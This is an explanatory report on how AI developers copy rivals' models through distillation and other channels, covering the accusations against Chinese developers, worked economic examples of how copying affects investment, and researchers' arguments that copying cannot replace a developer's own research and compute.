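# Copying Rivals' AI Models: Incentives, Investment and Safety among Competing Developers

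## What AI developers can copy from one another

Companies that build large AI models compete on what those models can do. A company that lacks a capability can develop it independently, which takes researchers, data and a great deal of compute (the processing power that runs experiments, trains models and serves users), or it can copy part of it from a rival. Copying, in the broad sense, means gaining a capability from a rival's model, staff, files or publications. Most of the public dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer that first builds a capability is the leader, the developer that takes it from the leader is the copier, and the time between the leader's release and the copier's comparable release is the lag. How easily copiers can follow leaders affects how much anyone invests in new models,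 and possibly how much they spend making those models safe.

### The competitors and their income

As of December 2026, three American companies lead AI development: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models in the United States. Microsoft trains models too, but its role as a seller of computing capacity is at least as important.

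China has more developers, and they are more varied. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all have their own model families, as do the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Many of these developers release open-weight models, which let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

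The open-weight developers are some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open-weight models' scores on an index designed for comparisons over time and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka points out that developers may have reached any of these scores earlier with models they kept private. The dates alone also don't show whether developers copied their rivals or worked independently.

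Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, many of them through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. These customers supplied about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of their contracts let them cut usage or leave with little or no notice. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, so creating new models cost about four times as much as running existing ones.

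OpenAI has a wider mix of revenue sources. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based APIs. Business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue, according to the company's president, Greg Brockman, in a report by 吕 for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, 2026). In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion and Anthropic's about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

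The other large companies mostly add models to businesses they already had. Google sells Gemini through subscriptions and its cloud service and builds it into its ad-funded search engine. Meta puts its models into its social apps, Microsoft sells AI assistants alongside its office software, and xAI sells subscriptions and API access to its Grok models. Developers that publish their weights can also earn money, because few customers own the hardware to run a very large model and many prefer to pay the developer to host it. Some companies publish only some of their models. Alibaba has released most of its models openly and kept its best ones closed, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

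### How a model is made, and where a rival's outputs enter

Training starts with pre-training. The developer collects an enormous body of text and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this step across trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has absorbed many facts, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

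In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer assembles prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The training uses much the same next-token procedure, but on far less text, chosen more selectively. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader or a test scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from running the code if the task is programming, or from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer if the task is writing an essay. Developers call SFT and RL together post-training and usually run several rounds.

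A rival's outputs are most directly useful in SFT, where they can replace answers written by people. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, judges that model-written data has largely replaced human-written data at this stage, because models now outdo most human writers at scale. The datasets have grown accordingly, from 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca, an early public example from 2023, to 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025.

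In RL, a rival's model can write the tasks or grade the attempts. Lambert estimates that having a person judge which answer is better costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while having a model do it costs less than a cent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs, describes Claude being used to produce answers for direct training, generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL, and grade answers against a scoring guide.

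A developer can buy the tasks and grading for reinforcement learning (RL) from a rival, but its own model must generate the attempts, because RL strengthens or weakens what that model already tends to do. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, adds that generating these attempts accounts for most of the compute used in RL.

Developers can make less use of bought model outputs in pre-training, mainly because it requires so much text. Some model-written text gets in anyway, because the public web contains a lot of it and developers use models to clean and rewrite documents. Meta used a model more intensively when it trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, so that the smaller models learned from it across the whole body of data. Epoch AI thinks an outsider would find that much harder to reproduce through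 external access.

### Two meanings of distillation

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the term knowledge distillation in 2015 for a specific technique in which the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution. In an invented example, a teacher given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" assigns "Canberra" a probability of 92 per cent as the next token, "Sydney" 6 per cent and "Melbourne" 1 per cent, with the rest spread over all other tokens. Ordinary training on the written answer shows the student only that "Canberra" came next. Training on the distribution also shows it that "Sydney" is a more likely wrong answer than "Melbourne", and that "banana" is almost impossible. Researchers call these target probabilities soft labels.

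In symbols, let *q* be the teacher's probability for a token, given the prompt and the text so far, and *p* the student's. At each position in the text the student minimises

−Σ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*),

where the sum runs over every token *k* in the vocabulary. This quantity, the cross-entropy, equals the teacher's own uncertainty plus a measure of how far *p* differs from *q* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The student cannot change the teacher's uncertainty. It can only lower the total by moving *p* towards *q*, and the divergence reaches zero when the two distributions are identical.

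The calculation needs *q* for the whole vocabulary at every position, but an ordinary API returns only the finished text. Some APIs have also returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but this leaves out nearly all of the distribution. Interconnects therefore treats the technical form as impossible with API models. Lambert adds that token-by-token matching requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often do not do.

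Distillation, in the looser sense used today, means training a "student" model on text from a stronger "teacher" model, usually bought through an API. If asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might answer, "Canberra. Sydney is larger, but Parliament has sat in Canberra since 1927." The copier stores the question as a prompt and the answer as its completion. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability that the student, given the prompt, assigns to each successive token of the completion. A copier would do this with many thousands of prompts, chosen in areas where its own model is weak, and would no longer need the teacher once it had collected the answers.

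The two meanings are related because training on bought text roughly approximates the 2015 method, though it loses the information about near misses. Ideally the student would match the teacher's distribution over whole answers, but there are far too many possible answers to sum over. In 2016, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush proposed a shortcut, which Lambert describes, that replaces the full distribution with a single high-probability answer from the teacher. The student's loss then reduces to −log *p*(answer | prompt), the same loss as in SFT.

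Training a student model on text that its teacher wrote has a further weakness. In use, the student must continue its own text, and one odd token can lead it into contexts that its training never covered. In the theory of imitation learning, a learner that errs at a rate ε per step can accumulate a loss on the order of ε*L*² over *L* steps. If the teacher corrects the learner's own attempts, the loss falls to the order of ε*L*. Lambert offers this only as an analogy for language models. The corresponding remedy, on-policy distillation, requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student has written. Lambert gives the need for matching tokens as part of the reason the method does well within a company's own model family.

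Reasoning models have made the difference in access between closed and open-weight models more important. They write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the answer, which is often more useful than the answer for training a student model. Developers of closed models stopped returning full traces through their APIs. According to Lambert, distillers have since turned more often to open-weight teachers, whose full traces anyone can read.

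### Four channels

A capability can pass between developers through four channels, one of which is a model's outputs. These outputs show how the model behaves only on the prompts the copier sent.

Weights and other internal files contain much more information. A copier with a leader's weights can run the model, fine-tune it, and read the complete probability distributions that an API withholds. Open-weight developers release their weights, but a copier of a closed model would have to steal them or get them from someone who did. A copier can also learn from other internal files, such as training code, datasets and records of experiments, how to use the present model and how to build the next one.

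Researchers who change employers take know-how with them, including which methods worked and which expensive ideas failed. They move in both directions between companies with a lot of compute and companies with less. Epoch AI also counts gossip among researchers as a way know-how spreads.

Publications include papers, technical reports and released code. DeepSeek, for instance, published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that any competitor can adopt. Even a bare product announcement shows rivals that something can be done and is worth attempting. Rivals mostly get ideas this way, and they still have to build the system and pay for their own training runs.

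### What developers allow and what they forbid

Distillation is a standard technique, and most uses of it are uncontroversial. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and says leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's "mini" models as an example.

Developers may also distil an open-weight model, or build on it directly, where its licence permits. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with its own R1 reasoning model to train smaller models based on the open-weight Qwen2.5 from its competitor Alibaba. Licences differ, so a developer that can download a model's weights may still be restricted in how it uses them.

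Unauthorised distillation, which US officials call "adversarial distillation", means distilling a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of service or access rules. Interconnects notes that API providers have long prohibited distillation for competitive purposes. US academics and builders of open models worried about this ban in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024, and no provider had acted against the smaller builders. Access rules separately restrict who can use a model. Anthropic, for example, does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a developer there would break its rules by gaining that access, even without training on Claude's outputs.

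The technique is the same whether the teacher is the developer's own model, an open-weight model or a rival's closed one. The question about Canberra and its answer look identical in each case. Whether the developer may use the pair depends only on its source and the terms attached to that source. Companies write those terms themselves, as contracts, and whether the law protects a model's outputs is a separate question.

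### Appropriability and spillover

When rivals copy the leader's work, the leader risks losing appropriability, the economic term for the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. Suppose a café owner spends a month perfecting a new pastry that is worth £1,000 a week to the town, counting customers' enjoyment as well as café profits. If the owner's profit from it is £600 a week, appropriability is 60 per cent. If the bakery across the road works out the recipe and the price falls, the owner might keep only £200, and appropriability drops to 20 per cent, even though the town has at least as much pastry as before.

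A spillover is a benefit that people or firms get from research they did not fund or carry out. Suppose a gardener on a cold hillside spends three summers finding out which tomato variety will ripen there, and the neighbours plant the same one the following spring. The gardener loses nothing if they all grow tomatoes for their own kitchens, but if they sell at the same market, the research has brought in new competitors.

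## The view that copying is cheap and discourages investment

Anthropic, OpenAI, the White House science office and the US security agencies argue that copying lets a rival gain new capabilities quickly and cheaply, at the expense of the developer that paid for the research. They also argue that copying weakens US export controls, which limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Their complaints are about Chinese developers and unauthorised distillation, but the economic argument would apply to a copier in any country.

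### The accusers' case

Anthropic claims that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, reported by The Standard, the company added that distillation could speed China's progress towards the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most advanced models. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities that OpenAI and other American developers had built, according to Taipei Times (2026).

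Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also made this charge in an April memo to federal agencies. He wrote that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. In ASIS International's fuller version of the claim, the models appear comparable only "on select benchmarks".

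The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and wrote that it gives the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs. The best-known evidence that Chinese developers are simply more efficient is DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no independent accounting. The omission also doesn't show that copying was cheap, because the more DeepSeek paid for the data, the less it saved.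 China's embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, rejected the charges as a deliberate attempt to hold back the country's work on AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The accusers explain plausibly where the savings come from. A leader pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones, while a copier sees only the finished behaviour. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare the copier to a restaurant owner who orders a famous rival's dish hundreds of times until the recipe is clear. A copier can also study several rivals at once. The agencies said that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief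 from the leading developers' industry body, describes distillation as transferring capability "with minimal performance loss", but this refers to the technique in general, not to what an outsider can achieve through an API.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* makes the economic argument most fully. American developers spend billions on compute and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, which works only while customers cannot get the same capabilities elsewhere. On this account, a copier that extracts those capabilities and publishes the weights is subsidising the world's AI users at the American developers' expense. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the allegations, if officials substantiated them, would mean that Chinese companies had used American models to develop comparable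 systems at lower cost, then sold subsidised versions in Western markets.

Wildeford and Bearman add that the damage could compound. Developers increasingly use their models to write code and run research, so a company that copies a good coding model also gets a better tool for building its next model.

### Copying and export controls

The United States restricts chip exports to keep Chinese developers short of compute. According to Just Security, a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. A leading developer uses much of its compute to discover how to make a model good at, say, long programming tasks. A copier that can buy examples of the finished behaviour needs less compute of its own, so the chip shortage matters less. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*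 (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, cites OpenAI's allegations as evidence that Chinese companies rely on distillation to get round the controls.

The export controls do not cover buying a model's answers. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, says in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

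Anthropic nevertheless sees copying as a reason for tighter chip controls. It argues that observers have mistaken Chinese developers' rapid progress for proof that the controls fail, when much of that progress depended on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so a shortage would restrict both independent training and distillation. These claims limit each other, however, because the more compute copying requires, the less it weakens the controls.

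Some supporters of this view treat the lag between Chinese and American models as evidence of copying. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that Chinese models were generally about seven months behind. Mahmood argued that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a consistent gap, while distillation naturally would. This inference is weak, because a company with less compute that reads the same published research could also trail by a fairly steady margin without training on anyone's outputs. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

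### A worked example

In this invented example, a leader spends $1,000m building a model that will sell for 12 months before newer models replace it. While the leader has no competitor, it earns $200m a month after the cost of serving customers. A copier spends $300m on the leader's outputs and on training, and releases a comparable model 4 months after the leader. The two companies then split the customers and cut prices to win them, so each earns $60m a month.

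Without a copier, the leader would earn $2,400m over the year and net $1,400m after the cost of building the model. With a copier, the leader would earn $800m in the first 4 months and $480m in the remaining 8, and net $280m. The copier would earn $480m over those 8 months and net $180m.

The second company could have built its own model for $1,000m. Even if it had released that model on the same day as the leader, 12 months at $60m a month would have brought in only $720m, a loss of $280m. At these prices, copying is the only way it can enter the market profitably.

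If *L* is the lag in months, the two profits, in millions of dollars, are

leader: 200*L* + 60(12 − *L*) − 1,000 = 140*L* − 280

copier: 60(12 − *L*) − 300 = 420 − 60*L*.

Each extra month before the copy appears is worth $140m to the leader and costs the copier $60m. The leader breaks even at a lag of 2 months, so it will not invest if it expects a copy sooner. The copier breaks even at 7 months. If the lag is between 2 and 7 months, the leader still builds the model and the copier still copies it.

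Stealing a model's weights would be the extreme case. Mahmood notes that a thief could reproduce the model's full capabilities without paying the training costs. If the lag and the copying cost were both close to zero, the leader would lose almost $280m and the thief would make almost $720m.

A penalty could also deter the copier if its expected cost, the chance of punishment multiplied by the amount lost, exceeded the copier's $180m profit in the example. A 30 per cent chance of losing $600m would just cancel that profit. Just Security describes the copiers' actual position as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". The United States could put them on the Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before supplying them, but as of October 2026 it had not done so over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

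At a lag of 4 months the leader still makes money, so copying reduces its profit without stopping the project. Copying discourages investment in projects that are more expensive or less certain. It lowers the most the leader can spend on a model and still break even from $2,400m to $1,280m. If one project in four fails and earns nothing, the leader makes an average profit of $800m per project without a copier but loses an average of $40m with one. The copier avoids this risk because it can wait to see which projects succeed.

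The two sellers together earn $120m a month, whereas the leader alone earned $200m. At least some of the difference goes to customers through lower prices. Customers therefore gain from the copying of a model that already exists, so the accusers' case depends on what happens to later models.

### What more competition changes

Competition from other developers affects several figures in the example. The table shows the two profits when one of them changes and the rest stay the same.

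| Change to the example | Leader's profit | Copier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $280m | $180m |
| The copy arrives after 2 months | $0 | $300m |
| The copy arrives after 7 months | $700m | $0 |
| The models sell for 9 months | $100m | $0 |
| Each seller earns $40m a month once the copy arrives | $120m | $20m |
| Each seller earns $20m a month once the copy arrives | −$40m | −$140m |

If rivals bring out new models more often, each model sells for a shorter time. This hurts both companies, but the copier becomes unprofitable first because it has already missed the first 4 months of sales. With a product life of 8 months, the copier would lose $60m, so it has no reason to enter. The leader would have the market to itself and net $600m, more than it made from a 12-month life with a copier. But if the copying lag also falls to 2 months, the copier makes $60m over the same 8-month product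 life and the leader loses $240m.

Thinner margins have a similar effect. A second copier might push each seller's income down to $40m a month, which leaves both copiers with a small profit. If monthly income falls below $37.5m, a copier that needs to make money from the model will stay out, but the leader can cope with anything above $25m. A copier with another source of money, such as government support or a larger business that benefits from cheap AI, may enter anyway. It could push prices low enough for the leader to lose money as well, which is why the allegation about subsidised models matters so much to the argument.

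Investors can also make it costly for a company to have no product that competes with a rival's release. Suppose the second company would lose $150m of existing business if it had nothing comparable to sell. Copying then leaves it $330m better off than doing nothing, and remains worthwhile at any lag up to 9.5 months, so the expected penalty needed to deter copying rises to $330m. Independent development would still leave the company $130m worse off than doing nothing, so the added pressure favours copying.

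Leading developers feel this pressure too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as claiming, in its October filing for a stock-market listing, that it will lose to rivals unless its AI systems can improve their own successors, and that it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. Osmonbekov asked Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, how investors would respond to the claim that Alibaba had copied Claude. Ritter thought some might value Anthropic more highly as a strategic company in the rivalry with China, but expected doubts about its future profits to matter more.

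### Why copiers do not hold back

Copiers depend on other developers to keep building new models. If the leader in the example stopped, the copier would lose its $180m and have to develop a model at a loss or go without one.

A lone copier would earn more over two or more models by waiting than by copying as quickly as it could. Suppose it found a way to cut its lag from 4 months to 1. It would earn $360m on the current model, but the leader would lose $140m and, expecting the same loss again, would not build another. If the copier instead waited 2 months, it would earn $300m and the leader would break even, so the leader might build another model for it to copy.

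This restraint fails when there are several copiers. A company that waits loses customers to those that don't, and one that never copies gives up all its profit. Neither choice would stop the leader from giving up, because the other companies would keep copying. Each copier therefore does best by copying as fast as it can, whatever the rest do, even though all of them would be worse off if the leader gave up. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each participant keeps the gain from its own choice but shares the harm with everyone else.

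An agreement among the copiers could in principle solve the problem, but each would be tempted to break it, and the others might not find out until the new model appeared. Wildeford and Bearman call distillation "a rational strategy" under present conditions because copiers can expect to lose very little compared with what they gain. They want governments to change these incentives, since they do not expect copiers to hold back on their own.

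Leading developers also have reason to spend too little on defence. If one blocks a copier, the copier can turn to another developer's model and produce a copy that competes with both, so the developer that paid for the block gets only part of the benefit. Anthropic says no company can solve the problem alone. Its June letter asked Congress to clarify antitrust law so that American developers could share information about detecting and preventing distillation, according to RANE (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the security agencies also called for a response involving government, industry and allied countries.

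### What the conclusion depends on

The leader in the example is in trouble because the copy arrives soon, customers accept it as a close substitute, and copying costs little. The accusers have some evidence that copiers move fast. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But after collecting answers, the copier must still train, test and release its own model. The 93-day gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first proprietary model with the same score gives a rough idea of how long a follower can take, though it does not show how much of the work was copying.

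The accusers are less consistent about whether a copy is a close substitute. Kratsios warned that copied models undermine the American market, but also said that foreign developers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In the same memo, he called distillation a "fragile" foundation that developers should not trust, Axios reported. Inferior copies could still undermine the market if customers want something cheap and good enough. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, doubts that large American businesses do. He told Osmonbekov that they would rather have the "brand new car" than a used one and do not yet trust Chinese models.

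Suppose the leader keeps earning $150m a month after the copy arrives and the copier earns only $30m. The leader nets $1,000m, while the copier loses $60m and would have done better not to copy.

The cost of copying matters just as much. If the copier has to spend $900m, perhaps because it must repeat most of the leader's training and experiments, its $180m profit becomes a $420m loss. It would then stay out of the market, and the leader would earn $1,400m again. In this example, copying is profitable only if it costs less than $480m, a little under half of what the leader spent.

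Supporters of this view admit that they do not know how much work copying saves. Just Security says outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a distillation campaign adds, and that the gain probably depends on how well the copier can fit the data into its own training. Wildeford and Bearman call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". They note that a rival's outputs can interact unpredictably with the rest of a model's training and do not always improve the model.

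## The view that copying cannot replace a developer's own research and compute

Some researchers accept that distillation helps but doubt that it decides which developers keep up. The best known is Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2. Beren Millidge, of the AI developer Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. Neither is neutral, since Lambert champions open models and opposes a broad crackdown on distillation, and Zyphra trains on other models' outputs. They argue that a copier still has much work to do after collecting its rival's answers.

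### Rival outputs give a model its start

A rival's reasoning traces give a newly pre-trained model examples to imitate, such as splitting up a problem, running a command, reading the error and trying something else. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* describes this as seeding behaviour. Developers do it in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and SFT. The new model also picks up the rival model's mannerisms, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. This suggests that Claude's text reached their training data, but it is a poor measure of how much ability they gained from it.

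After the first round of SFT, the developer has its own model write more examples, discards any that fail a check, trains the model again and moves on to reinforcement learning (RL). According to Lambert's summary, Z.ai's GLM-5 went through one stage of SFT and then three of RL, one each for reasoning, agentic tasks (long jobs done with software tools) and general use.

Lambert and Brand argue in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a million long examples from Claude or GPT would once have taken a copier much closer to the frontier than it would now. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning (RL), which accounts for a growing part of a model's final performance. But SFT can account for a smaller share of performance and still add as much as before. For example, SFT might add 10 points to a test score in each of two successive generations,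 while RL adds 10 in the first and 40 in the second. SFT's share of the gain would fall from a half to a fifth, but the copier would still get 10 points from it.

### Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

During reinforcement learning (RL), a rival's solution cannot replace the student model's own attempts, because it contains none of the student's mistakes and may use an approach the student would almost never take. Millidge thinks that adding distilled data during RL does harm.

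Some of those attempts must also succeed, or RL has nothing to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, a 2025 paper, gives this as a reason to train on another model's traces first. If the model solves the problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in 16 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance. If SFT raises its success rate to one in 10, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

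A good starting point therefore saves a lot of compute, but a developer can create one without copying a rival. Millidge describes a slow method in which the developer samples many attempts, keeps the best, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. In its original R1 paper, DeepSeek used RL alone to turn a pre-trained model into a reasoning model. Millidge concedes that this was less efficient and that the result was "slightly wonky". The inefficiency matters most to developers with few chips, who also have the most reason to copy.

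A rival's model could grade the attempts instead of making them, but Lambert thinks this would be far too expensive. A large RL run involves millions of attempts, perhaps 20 to 40 million in the case of the American developer Thinking Machines. Sending each one to a top model would also be extremely slow, and might work no better than using the developer's own grader. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, some of them for grading. Interconnects considers that volume negligible for training a large model. Even if every exchange graded one attempt, they would cover less than 1 per cent of a run of 20 million.

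### The strongest model is not always the best teacher

The most capable model available is not always the best teacher for a copier. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired different teachers and students. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 often did little to improve a very small student, and teachers from an unfamiliar model family often gave worse results. One explanation, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes from earlier research, is that a student can fail to learn from examples that are too complex for it.

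Lambert has run into the same problem. The best open dataset for reasoning SFT still relies on QwQ-32B, an old model by the field's standards, and researchers have struggled to get better results with stronger teachers. Lambert isn't sure that even Claude's full reasoning traces would make an Olmo model smarter. Interconnects adds that some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make the student worse.

Other experiments favour strong teachers. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) used the same prompts with QwQ-32B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the strongest of the three produced the best student. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French developer Mistral, reports that the weaker of two teachers was better in pre-training, but that the students benefited from a more capable teacher in post-training. The post-training result matters more here because that is where an outsider would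 mostly use purchased answers. Together, the experiments show that a copier has to find out by trial which teacher suits its own model, and those trials take compute and skilled staff. They don't show that access to the best models is worthless.

### Prompts and environments are scarce

RL also requires problems for the model to practise on. For agentic tasks, each problem comes with an environment, such as a copy of a software project with tests that score the model's changes. The problems must be hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that it always fails, and the tests must be difficult to cheat. Lambert says writing prompts is often the hardest part of the work today. Millidge thinks developers are held back more often by a lack of varied environments and reliable scoring than by the lack of a good starting point.

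American developers buy much of this material from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay experts to solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Millidge calls this distilling from humans and suspects that Chinese developers prefer to distil from models because it is cheaper and easier.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of China's leading developers in 2026 and found no comparable data industry there. One team had tried local vendors and given up because the quality was poor. Xu thinks this explains why the developers Anthropic had accused of copying at that point, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were all independent, whereas developers inside large technology companies can draw on data from their parents' other businesses. If American developers managed to block copying, Xu would expect the independents to suffer a temporary setback before a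 Chinese data industry grew up. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing about new Chinese data vendors.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson draws the opposite conclusion from the scarcity, arguing in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that RL has made distillation more valuable because Chinese developers can use American models as teachers instead of building environments from scratch. Lambert answers that grading millions of attempts would cost too much. That is a convincing objection to using American models for grading, but not to having them write the problems, because a developer can buy a problem once and have its own model attempt it thousands of times. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes RL on problems written by a stronger model as an indirect form of distillation, in which the student learns some of the teacher's physics without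 copying its reasoning style. The teacher's ability limits what such problems can teach, and the copier still has to check them and run the training.

### An API as rented compute

Every answer from an API uses the provider's chips, so a developer that buys answers is in effect renting compute by the request. Interconnects argues that this is why Chinese developers have probably become good at distillation. Some can't get enough chips to spend all the money they have for research compute, and an API is one of the few other ways to buy it. Getting around a ban on API access is also much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. A buyer can also stop at any time, without the heavy financial commitment of a large computing cluster.

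Purchased answers can also be reused. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and could reuse them without querying o1 again.

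A developer cannot use a rival's compute for reinforcement learning (RL) in this way, because its own model has to make the attempts it learns from. It can buy data through the rival's API and save its own chips for RL. This lets it do more RL with the same chips, but it still needs them.

### Why a copier needs research of its own

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models existed. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a firm's research not only produces new findings but also helps the firm understand and use the findings of others. They called this ability absorptive capacity.

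In a simplified version of their model, let *M* be the firm's own research and *S* the knowledge available from rivals. The firm can absorb a fraction *γ* of *S*, and that fraction rises with *M*. Its total gain in knowledge is

*M* + *γ*(*M*) × *S*.

Suppose, for illustration, that rivals' outputs and papers contain 100 units of useful knowledge. A developer that does 10 units of its own research can absorb a tenth of that knowledge, gaining 20 units in all. A developer that does 40 units can absorb half, gaining 90. The extra 30 units of research add 70 units of knowledge, but would add only 30 if there were nothing to copy. Copying and research are complements in this case, because having more to copy makes research more worthwhile. If anyone could absorb all 100 units without expertise, the extra research would add only its own 30, and a copier might well skip it.

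The theory predicts that AI developers with access to the same model outputs will get very different results from them. Lambert and Brand similarly argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with open-weight models like GLM or Kimi by training on their outputs, and this has not happened. The theory also predicts that copiers will keep paying for research. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. This fits the prediction but doesn't show how much they would use if they could not copy.

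*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's own research matters more for learning when a field moves fast, its findings build on one another, and much of its know-how is unwritten. All three conditions describe AI development reasonably well. But finished reasoning traces are unusually explicit, and a competent team can fine-tune on them with standard methods. Copying should therefore work best for a narrow skill that the traces show in full, and worst for the know-how behind a whole training process. The paper's evidence came from American manufacturers in the 1970s, so its theory is only a guide to what to look for in AI.

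A copier that cuts back on research would also lose some of its ability to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Xu goes further and suggests that Chinese developers that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off from it could make them stronger in the long run. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* repeats this suggestion.

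### Where copying could still matter

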